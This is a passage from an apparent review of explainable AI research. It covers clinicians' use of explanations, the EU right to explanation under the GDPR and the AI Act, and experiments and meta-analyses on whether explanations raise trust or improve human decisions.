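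Clinicians had little use for explanations that told them what they already knew. Ten of the 14 in Australia wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, rather than routine facts such as length of stay. Many clinicians also wanted the model to include information it had never received. The Danish psychologists wanted the model to include what patients had written in their own words, which sometimes changes the meaning of a score. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed LIME explanations to 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The staff interpreted the predictions through familiar laboratory values, but said patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessment of risk.

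An explanation method cannot add information that the model lacks, but by listing what the model used, it can let an expert see what was left out. If the model had no housing data, for example, an expert who knows that a patient has just lost their home can allow for that. A plain list of the model's inputs would be nearly as useful for this purpose.

### When two methods disagree

Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians two explanations, computed with different methods, of the same correct warning. For one patient, the first method's top-ranked factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of the second method's three factors matched it. For another patient, both methods named the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

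Most participants weren't troubled by this. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, whose condition depends on much more than the displayed factors. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what is wrong is the staff's job.

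This is a sensible way to treat a warning whose only consequence is that somebody examines the patient. It would be less sensible if the explanation determined the treatment, such as when staff gave antibiotics because a chart attributed the warning to the patient's temperature. Nobody on a ward knows in advance which warnings are correct, but the interviews covered only correct ones, so the study can't show what clinicians would do with two conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

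Rahman and colleagues judged an explanation by whether it named the vital sign that set off the alarm, which is a test of plausibility. The model makes its prediction hours before the alarm and may have used other signs, so the method that seemed wrong could have been the one faithful to the model. The clinicians had no way to tell, and half of them said they wanted explanations that fit how they think about a patient.

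### The favourite explanation and the clearest one

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) compared three explanations of one prediction in interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. A random forest had used seven blood values to predict that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse. The participants saw a SHAP bar chart, a table with three counterfactuals, and a rule from Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the same prediction. They received a short introduction to each.

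| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Participants who misread it or were unsure what it meant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.26 | 7 of 15 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.20 | 6 of 15 |
| Anchors | 2.53 | 4 of 15 |

The most popular explanation also confused the most people, although the numbers are too small for the ranking to mean much. Some misunderstandings were more serious than others. Someone who doesn't know what a SHAP value is can still see which bar is longest, and a brief explanation cleared up the confusion. The six people who misread the counterfactuals thought the three rows were measurements of the patient at successive times. A doctor who made this mistake on a ward would wrongly believe that the patient's blood values had changed.

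Some who read the table correctly still disagreed about its use. One cardiologist thought it showed which treatments to pursue. Others warned that it might lead somebody to give a blood transfusion just because the model's risk score falls when haemoglobin rises. One objected that a sodium level in the table would be "incompatible with life". As in the earlier diabetes example, the counterfactuals describe only how the model behaves.

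SHAP was popular partly because people could read it quickly, and ten participants said it matched their clinical judgement. The Anchors rule also matched their judgement, but ten found it too simple, and one said, "I already knew that." Eight of the 15 wanted to combine explanations. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and offering the counterfactuals on request, which seems reasonable for people with little time. However, these opinions all concern a single case and a prototype, and Haas and colleagues did not test whether any of the explanations improved decisions.

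### Developers misread explanations too

Developers can misread explanations even though they know how models work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using either SHAP or an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as missing values filled in with an average. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could correctly describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some used the charts to explain away patterns that should have made them suspicious.

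An additive model's curves are exactly what the model computes, so these readers could misread even a perfectly faithful explanation. The study is from 2020, and data scientists have since had time to become familiar with both tools. But the German interviews suggest that SHAP still isn't self-explanatory, at least to people outside the field.

Developers have an advantage over doctors because they can test their reading of a chart by changing an input and running the model again, but they don't always do so. Huang and colleagues describe a comparison in which Hu and colleagues (2021) computed SHAP scores for three models of how much water evaporates from land and plants: one built from physical equations, a random forest and a deep network. The network's scores looked more like those of the physical model, which suggested that the random forest was inaccurate. This is a good way to choose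 a model if the physical equations are right, but if they are missing something, it favours the model that is missing the same thing.

### Can people learn from a model?

Samek and colleagues' third reason for explaining predictions was that people can learn from the system. In the study of Go professionals, players improved once they could see a program's plans, but they may simply have benefited from practising with it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people specific ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

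The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that were stronger along the line of play it chose than along lines it rejected. Each direction might represent a concept the program used. They kept only those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people, and that could be taught. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of the network that hadn't learned it on positions that expressed it strongly, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's moves in other such positions.

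Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions for several of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions for the same concepts. All four did better the second time. This is encouraging, but the study was very small and had no comparison group that practised on other positions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts. The grandmasters saw only positions and strong moves, as in ordinary chess study, without heatmaps or descriptions of the concepts. The explanation method's contribution was to choose the positions.

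A clearer case comes from mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a network to use measurements of a knot's geometry to predict its signature, a number from algebra. The network's success suggested a relationship between the geometry and the signature that mathematicians hadn't known about. Sensitivity analysis showed that three of the measurements mattered most, and a network given only those three did about as well. Mathematicians combined the three into a single quantity and proposed a formula relating it to the signature. They found knots that didn't fit the formula, corrected it, and proved the new version.

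The proof is valid whether or not the sensitivity scores were faithful. An explanation used this way only has to suggest a hypothesis that someone can test by other means. A doctor needs an explanation to meet a much higher standard when it is the only evidence about a prediction.

Tuia and colleagues hope for the same in Earth science. They write that analysing how a model works can help scientists test new hypotheses and gain knowledge, though they think understanding the Earth will also require learning about causes. Huang and colleagues list dozens of studies that offer such insights, but many of these studies propose a hypothesis without testing it. For example, SHAP scores in one study indicated that rain runs off more readily where the slope is steeper than 20%, but researchers would need to measure runoff on slopes to know whether this is true outside the model.

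Madakumbura and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on climate simulations to identify the year from a map of that year's heaviest rainfall. Weather varies randomly from year to year, so the network could succeed only by finding a pattern that changes steadily as the climate warms. Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed where on the map the pattern lay. The researchers then applied the network to real rainfall records and detected the signal in all the global datasets they used. The finding that human influence is visible in extreme rainfall depends on this test, but the heatmaps made it more credible because climate scientists could compare the pattern with known physics.

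### Asking a satellite image a question

Tuia and colleagues also propose letting people who would never read a heatmap ask questions about satellite images in ordinary language. This is one of their six directions, and they hope that within ten years search engines will understand such questions, adapt to different kinds of request and be "usable for everyone". The obstacles they saw in 2021 included a limited choice of topics and a lack of large-scale infrastructure. *Artificial intelligence to advance Earth observation* (Tuia, Schindler and colleagues, 2023) again treated interaction in language as part of making satellite data useful outside the field. General-purpose models can now answer questions about images, so the interface itself is no longer the main difficulty.

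This proposal would make outputs usable without explaining them. An aid worker who asks "Which of these villages can still be reached by road?" needs an answer and has no reason to care which pixels produced it. But a wrong answer is harder to notice in a fluent sentence than on a map where a road visibly runs through a lake. Returning the image with the relevant roads marked would help users check the answer themselves.

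Tuia and colleagues also want people to be able to query and challenge a model about its "inner reasoning", which is much harder. If a question is about a road, someone can check the answer on the ground, but a model's account of its own reasoning may leave out what actually influenced it, as the experiments with hints showed.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Samek and colleagues' fourth reason was the law. They assumed that new European rules gave people a "right to explanation", a phrase Goodman and Flaxman had popularized in a 2016 paper on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Others soon disputed whether the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, contained such a right.

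The GDPR's binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Only a recital mentions an explanation of the particular decision, and recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights of their own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded that the GDPR guaranteed no right to an explanation of individual decisions, and that a general description of how the system works would be enough. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and that being entitled to such information amounts to a right to explanation.

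An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's highest court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was taken. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data was used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

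The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 as something companies could offer whether or not the law required it. The words "actually applied" also seem to mean that an explanation must be faithful to how the score was produced. A company would presumably break the law if it sent customers a plausible list of reasons that had not driven the score, even if every customer found the list helpful.

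Companies can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court interpreted this condition broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. But the right probably doesn't apply when a doctor weighs a model's output with much other evidence before making the decision.

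Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article applies to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Most medical devices fall under a different annex, so a patient usually can't use Article 86 to ask about a diagnostic model.

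The start date of this right is hard to establish. On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte confirms is unchanged in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, where the Omnibus amended other articles but didn't change the date from which Article 86 applies.

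Article 86 probably gives people very little before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system legally has that status yet. The Omnibus also exempts most high-risk systems that are in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its credit model unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. Until December 2027, someone refused credit by an automated system in the EU has a better claim under the GDPR.

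## Whether explanations raise trust

The last step in the argument for explaining predictions is that explanations lead people to trust a model where it deserves trust. Most experiments test the simpler claim that explanations make people trust a model more. On average, explanations do raise trust slightly, but many of the studies are weak, and explanations that contain no information can have a similar effect.

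### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. In the Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), people rate their agreement with 19 statements from 1 to 5, for a total between 19 and 95. Some statements concern the system's reliability or its developers' intentions, and others concern the person's experience with similar systems or general attitude to automation. Some researchers instead ask for a single trust rating after each prediction, and others measure behaviour, such as how often people change their answer to match the model's. Raees and Papangelis call what people report "perceived" trust and what they do "demonstrated" trust, which is close to reliance.

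These measures can disagree because behaviour depends on more than trust. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis won't change it to match a model's, even if the doctor generally trusts the model. Questionnaires can also give higher scores for misplaced trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used a scale that included the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Agreeing was a mistake, since the better of the two models was right about 90% of the time, but it raised a participant's trust score.

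*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) measured trust through both a questionnaire and participants' behaviour. Participants labelled items with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time and gave faithful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for the 97% classifier. In their behaviour, however, participants showed the most trust in the 76% classifier when its explanations were faithful and the most mistrust in it when they were random, a difference that did not appear in the questionnaire.

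### A correlation of about 0.2

The broadest summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025). Atf and Lewis searched three databases for work published between 2017 and 2024 and kept 90 studies from the 1,305 records they found. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2.

A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust ($0.2^2 = 0.04$). Suppose half of a group of people see explanations and half don't. The correlation then corresponds to a difference between the two averages of

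$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.4}{0.98} \approx 0.41$$

standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve in both halves, a random person who saw explanations would trust the model more than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time. Without any effect, the figure would be 50%.

The average also hides large differences between studies. Atf and Lewis report an $I^2$ of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results goes beyond what chance would produce. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within

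$$0.196 \pm 1.96 \times 0.095$$

or between about 0.01 and 0.38. Somebody who adds explanations to a new system could therefore see almost no change in trust or a fairly large one, and the average doesn't help them predict which.

Atf and Lewis are also careless with their numbers. They give the main result as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with different confidence intervals. That difference is too small to matter, but the test statistic also changes, from 17.1 to 7.7. A value of 7.7 would imply an interval from about 0.14 to 0.24, much wider than either reported interval. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the results section. Weak is correct by their own scale, which covers 0.1 to 0.3. They also write that they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, but describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews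 and observation.

A more serious problem is that a correlation can't show that explanations cause trust. In a survey, the same people may rate a system's explainability and their trust in it, and someone who likes the system will probably rate both highly. Atf and Lewis don't separate such surveys from experiments that gave explanations to only some people. Their data therefore don't establish their conclusion that explainability "does indeed bolster trust."

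### Clinicians and medical images

Results from medical imaging look more favourable. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 33 measured trust or confidence directly. Trust rose in 24, results were mixed in seven, one found no effect, and one found a decrease.

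In the study that found a decrease, ten radiologists looking for lesions in prostate scans trusted the model less after seeing attributions that located the lesions poorly. In the study that found no effect, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, and their trust did not change as the explanations became more detailed. Among the studies with mixed results, one found that the effect depended on how fine-grained the heatmaps were, and another found that it varied between explanation methods.

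The count of 24 out of 33 doesn't measure how large the increases in trust were, and some of them may not be increases at all. Twenty of the 51 studies had no formal comparison, so clinicians only rated a model that came with explanations. A high rating in such a study doesn't show that the clinicians would have trusted the model less without the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues also accepted ratings of an explanation's plausibility as a measure of trust, although a doctor can find a heatmap plausible and still doubt the diagnosis.

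Most of the studies were small as well, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. The one they considered most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. Counterfactuals produced the most trust. But the participants weren't medical experts, and because all three groups received explanations, the study can't show whether explanations raise trust.

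### The melanoma study

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments with doctors, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). They built a system that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It explains its diagnosis by naming the features and outlining them on the image.

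The 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases, first on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. After each image in the last two phases, they rated their trust in the system's decision on a scale up to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5%.

The average rating rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95, or about 3.5%. The 17.5% figure is apparently an average of the percentage changes for single images, and such an average exaggerates increases. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating hasn't changed.

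The increase in trust may not come from the explanations. Every clinician saw them in the last phase, after more practice with the system, and that phase also showed the system's certainty level. Diagnostic accuracy didn't rise significantly, though *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, found a small gain.

Agreement with the system mattered far more to clinicians' trust than explanation did. Their average trust rating was 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the system's and 4.8 when it didn't, a gap more than ten times as large as the gain between the phases. Doctors are unlikely to report trusting a diagnosis they think is wrong, which suggests that a trust rating for a single image largely measures whether the doctor agrees.

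Chanda and colleagues also expected clinicians to trust the system more when it named the same features they had picked themselves. When clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and this overlap was only 0.087. The correlation was statistically significant and, as expected, absent in the phase without explanations, but it is too weak for the overlap to explain much of the clinicians' trust.

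### Explanation or practice?

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. A program recommended settings by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. The researchers made the recommended settings slightly wrong so that participants had to improve them.

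Each participant first cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three more with both the recommendation and an explanation. A third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as sentences. All three formats showed which settings to leave alone, and the rules and sentences also gave a range for each of the other settings. The average total score on the Trust in Automation (TiA) questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, with no significant difference between the formats.

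This is a rise of 2.6 points on a scale that spans 76, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. On the published averages, roughly half of it came from the statements about people's familiarity with similar systems and their general attitude to automation. An explanation of one egg cooker has no obvious reason to change either, but half an hour of using it might. The score for how understandable and predictable the system was, which an explanation ought to raise, didn't change significantly. (Two separate questions about understanding did show an improvement.)

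The explanations also helped people succeed. Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly in the first half and 54% in the second, so they may have trusted the program more because their eggs turned out better. The study had no group that cooked all six eggs without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from practice.

### Empty explanations

In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people using a library photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if they heard "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first.

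Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten read that the app calculates calorie needs and nutritional values from the mother's details.

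| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that its information was truthful | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations worked about as well as the informative ones, and slightly more people felt they had understood the algorithm after reading the empty ones. The app was a mock-up that had no algorithm and showed everybody the same meals, so even the informative explanations described calculations that never took place.

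With ten people in a group, the exact numbers mean little. One of the supposedly empty explanations also stated that the recommended meal would give the best result. People who chose the salad may have believed this claim, which the group without explanations apparently never saw. Still, the study shows why comparing explanations with no explanation is not enough. If SHAP charts raise trust in an experiment, the cause might be the information in the charts or just the presence of something that looks like a reason. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees empty explanations, but neither the melanoma study nor the egg study had one.

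*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did include such a group. In it, 189 Americans practised choosing the best age to start claiming a state pension. After each attempt, a third of them read a useful explanation of the right answer, a third read one without new information, and a third saw only the right answer. People rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, but those who had read useful ones made smaller errors in a later test than those who had read empty ones. The ratings measured satisfaction rather than trust, but they had the same weakness, because they didn't show whether people had learned anything from the explanations.

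Shymanski and colleagues describe a study in which empty explanations raised trust only when people believed a human had written them. In Langer's experiment, the effect of an empty reason also depended on the request being small. A doctor deciding on an operation might examine a reason more carefully than somebody choosing lunch, but Eiband and colleagues left high-risk decisions for later work.

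### Expertise, clarity and visible errors

Expertise doesn't have a simple effect on trust. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) showed food-price forecasts to four agricultural specialists who had experience with predictive models. The specialists rated their trust eight times, from 0 to 24, as they saw more information about the forecasts, such as the uncertainty and how well the model fitted past prices. Only two of the four trusted the model throughout.

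Interviews suggested why. One specialist trusted a forecast less because it rose more steeply than he expected, while another trusted the same forecast because prices usually rise. A third assumed that the researchers knew what they were doing. The model was a simple curve that Ooge and Verbert had extended five years into the future, only for illustration. Four people can't show how common these reactions are, but they do show that the same display can lead people to trust or distrust a forecast, depending on what they already believe.

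The length of an explanation may matter too. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. A full explanation lists all the reasons for an action, while a contrastive one gives only the reasons for choosing it over a particular alternative. People trusted the system less with full explanations than with none. They trusted it more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, though they didn't consistently prefer the contrastive ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

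People also lose trust when they see mistakes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that trust depends on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe. Even a corrected mistake can lower trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people each planned a course schedule with a human adviser. People trusted the adviser less if the adviser overlooked a problem, even though every schedule was correct in the end. When an AI assistant caught the problem, they didn't trust the assistant any more than before. The study involved no explanations, but it suggests that an explanation that exposes a model's mistake could lower trust even if somebody then fixes the model.

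### Should explanations raise trust at all?

A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust, so an experiment that counts every increase in trust as a success is measuring the wrong thing. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, write that readable models "could also engender distrust" and merely let people work out whether trust is deserved. Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on a system's trustworthiness rather than try to influence how people feel about it.

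Raising trust is useful only if the model deserves it, so a proper test needs both a good and a bad model, each with and without explanations. If $T$ is the average trust in each of the four conditions, the result that matters is

$$\Delta = \big(T^{\text{good}}_{\text{with}} - T^{\text{good}}_{\text{without}}\big) - \big(T^{\text{bad}}_{\text{with}} - T^{\text{bad}}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

If explanations raise trust in both models by half a point, $\Delta$ is zero, because people are no better at telling the models apart. A positive $\Delta$ means that explanations helped them do so.

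Few studies allow this calculation. Neither the melanoma study nor the egg study compared a good model with a bad one. In the husky experiment, LIME's explanations reduced students' trust in a bad classifier, but the experiment didn't include a good one, and similar explanations might have lowered trust in that too. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did compare sound and faulty dog-breed classifiers. On a five-point scale, the median ratings from people who received no warning give a $\Delta$ of 1 for heatmaps and concept scores, and 0 for influential training images. This is modest support for two of the three kinds of explanation.

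The experiment with the 97%, 76% and 3% classifiers suggests the opposite. Explanations lowered reported trust in the best classifier and left it unchanged for the worst, so $\Delta$ was negative. Participants distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation it came with, presumably because they could see its mistakes. This is reassuring, but it also means they had little left to learn about it from the explanations. Explanations would be more useful for a model whose faults aren't obvious from its answers.

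Explanations can lower trust in a good model if they look strange. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to a human or didn't. When the explanations didn't make sense, people underestimated how often the classifier was right, even though they could watch its performance. They judged the model partly by how plausible its explanations looked, which can mislead people about both good and bad models.

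Sunny's loan experiment had the right design, with a good model, a bad model and four explanation conditions. But it had only 15 participants, and each saw one kind of explanation, so each condition had about four people. Average trust rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, but the paper gives no separate averages for the two models. It also reports that people were more accepting of the bad model when they could follow or question its reasoning, which is the outcome described in the objection.

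The melanoma study also offers some evidence, although it used only one model. In its last phase, the screen showed whether the system was confident or uncertain about each diagnosis. Clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for the confident diagnoses and 6.96 for the uncertain ones.

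## Whether explanations improve decisions

Suppose an AI gives an answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. When its users reject an answer, they work the case out themselves and are right 70% of the time. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 64 cases right by accepting the answer and 16.8 of the other 24 by working them out, which makes 80.8. Explanations could change this for better or worse:

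| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 80.8 |
| Explanation that persuades | 95% | 95% | 79.5 |
| Explanation that helps users tell right from wrong | 95% | 30% | 88.6 |

With the persuasive explanation, the users do slightly worse than the AI would alone. If $a$ is the share of right answers they accept and $b$ the share of wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

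$$70 + 24a - 14b$$

An explanation that raises both shares by 10 percentage points adds one correct decision, even though users are no better at spotting errors. The explanation helps only because this AI is more accurate than the users. If the AI were right in only 60 cases, the formula would be $70 + 18a - 28b$, and the same explanation would lead to one fewer correct decision. So more accurate decisions don't prove that explanations reduce overreliance.

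### The average effect is small

The largest summary of such experiments, Haag's meta-analysis, pools 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared groups of people who made the same kind of decision with different kinds of support. People who saw AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but this figure combines the benefits of the prediction and the explanation. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, they did 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw explanations would beat a random person who saw only predictions about 52.5% of the time.

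Even this may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Haag rated this risk by checking, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Gain over AI-only support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

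The low-risk studies give no clear evidence of any gain. Haag reports the middle result as significant, but its interval includes zero. The gain by type of explanation was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

An earlier meta-analysis had found much the same. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine articles and estimated a gain of 0.59 over no support and 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) over AI-only support. The two analyses share some experiments, so neither independently confirms the other. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag treated it as part of AI-only support.

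Even if the average effect is near zero, some explanations could help a lot and others could do harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Results in Haag's larger collection were more uniform. Leaving out five unusual results removed most of the variation between studies, and the average stayed at about 0.1. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy in classification tasks. It excludes experiments in which people saw the explanation after deciding, so it can't show whether explanations teach people to do better next time, as they did in the pension experiment.

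### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may assume that an AI knows what it is doing because it explains itself. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than \$15,000. Participants made their own judgement, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. About half of them also saw SHAP scores. The researchers had tampered with the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a right judgement to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong one to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done better without the AI.

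People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. People who held either belief more strongly switched to wrong answers more often. After Matschak and colleagues controlled for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. The researchers conclude that explanations help people examine advice but also encourage them to defer to it.

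This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured beliefs with a questionnaire afterwards, and people who had followed the AI's advice may have rated it favourably on everything. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to a wrong answer was about 0.1, which could be chance in a sample of 200.

Making a model readable can also make its errors harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for Rudin's case for readable models, because a user can see the model's whole rule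 and still fail to notice an apartment that the rule doesn't fit.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that overreliance is often a choice. People check an AI's answer when the effort is small compared with what they gain. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a text may find that reading the AI's argument takes as long as reading the text.

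To test this, they asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve by hand, the path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because they are slow to follow. In an extreme version, the path turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

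In another experiment, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking a maze is worth at most 0.2 cents on average at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the bonus was higher, and the highlighted path still helped.

The researchers had also expected the path to help in medium mazes. When it didn't, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. This kind of account can fit almost any result unless somebody measures the effort involved beforehand. A final experiment partly addressed this by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

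It is also doubtful whether the paths were explanations in the XAI sense. The researchers generated them for a simulated AI, so there was no model to explain. A path is a proposed solution that anyone can check against the walls. A heatmap of the squares that influenced a real network would be much harder to use.

### Explanations that let users verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. When a problem is hard to solve but easy to check, an AI can do the slow work while a person catches its mistakes. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer rather than helping the user check it.

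Suppose an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it. The reader can check the answer in seconds. Now suppose it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. Those words may be what drove the prediction, but the reviewer could still call the film terrible at the end, so the reader has to read the whole review to check the prediction.

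Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In eight of them, people with an explained AI did better than both the AI alone and people working alone. In three of those eight, people who saw only predictions and confidence scores also beat both. In the other five, which include the maze experiments, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. This pattern fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allow verification, and the results were already published.

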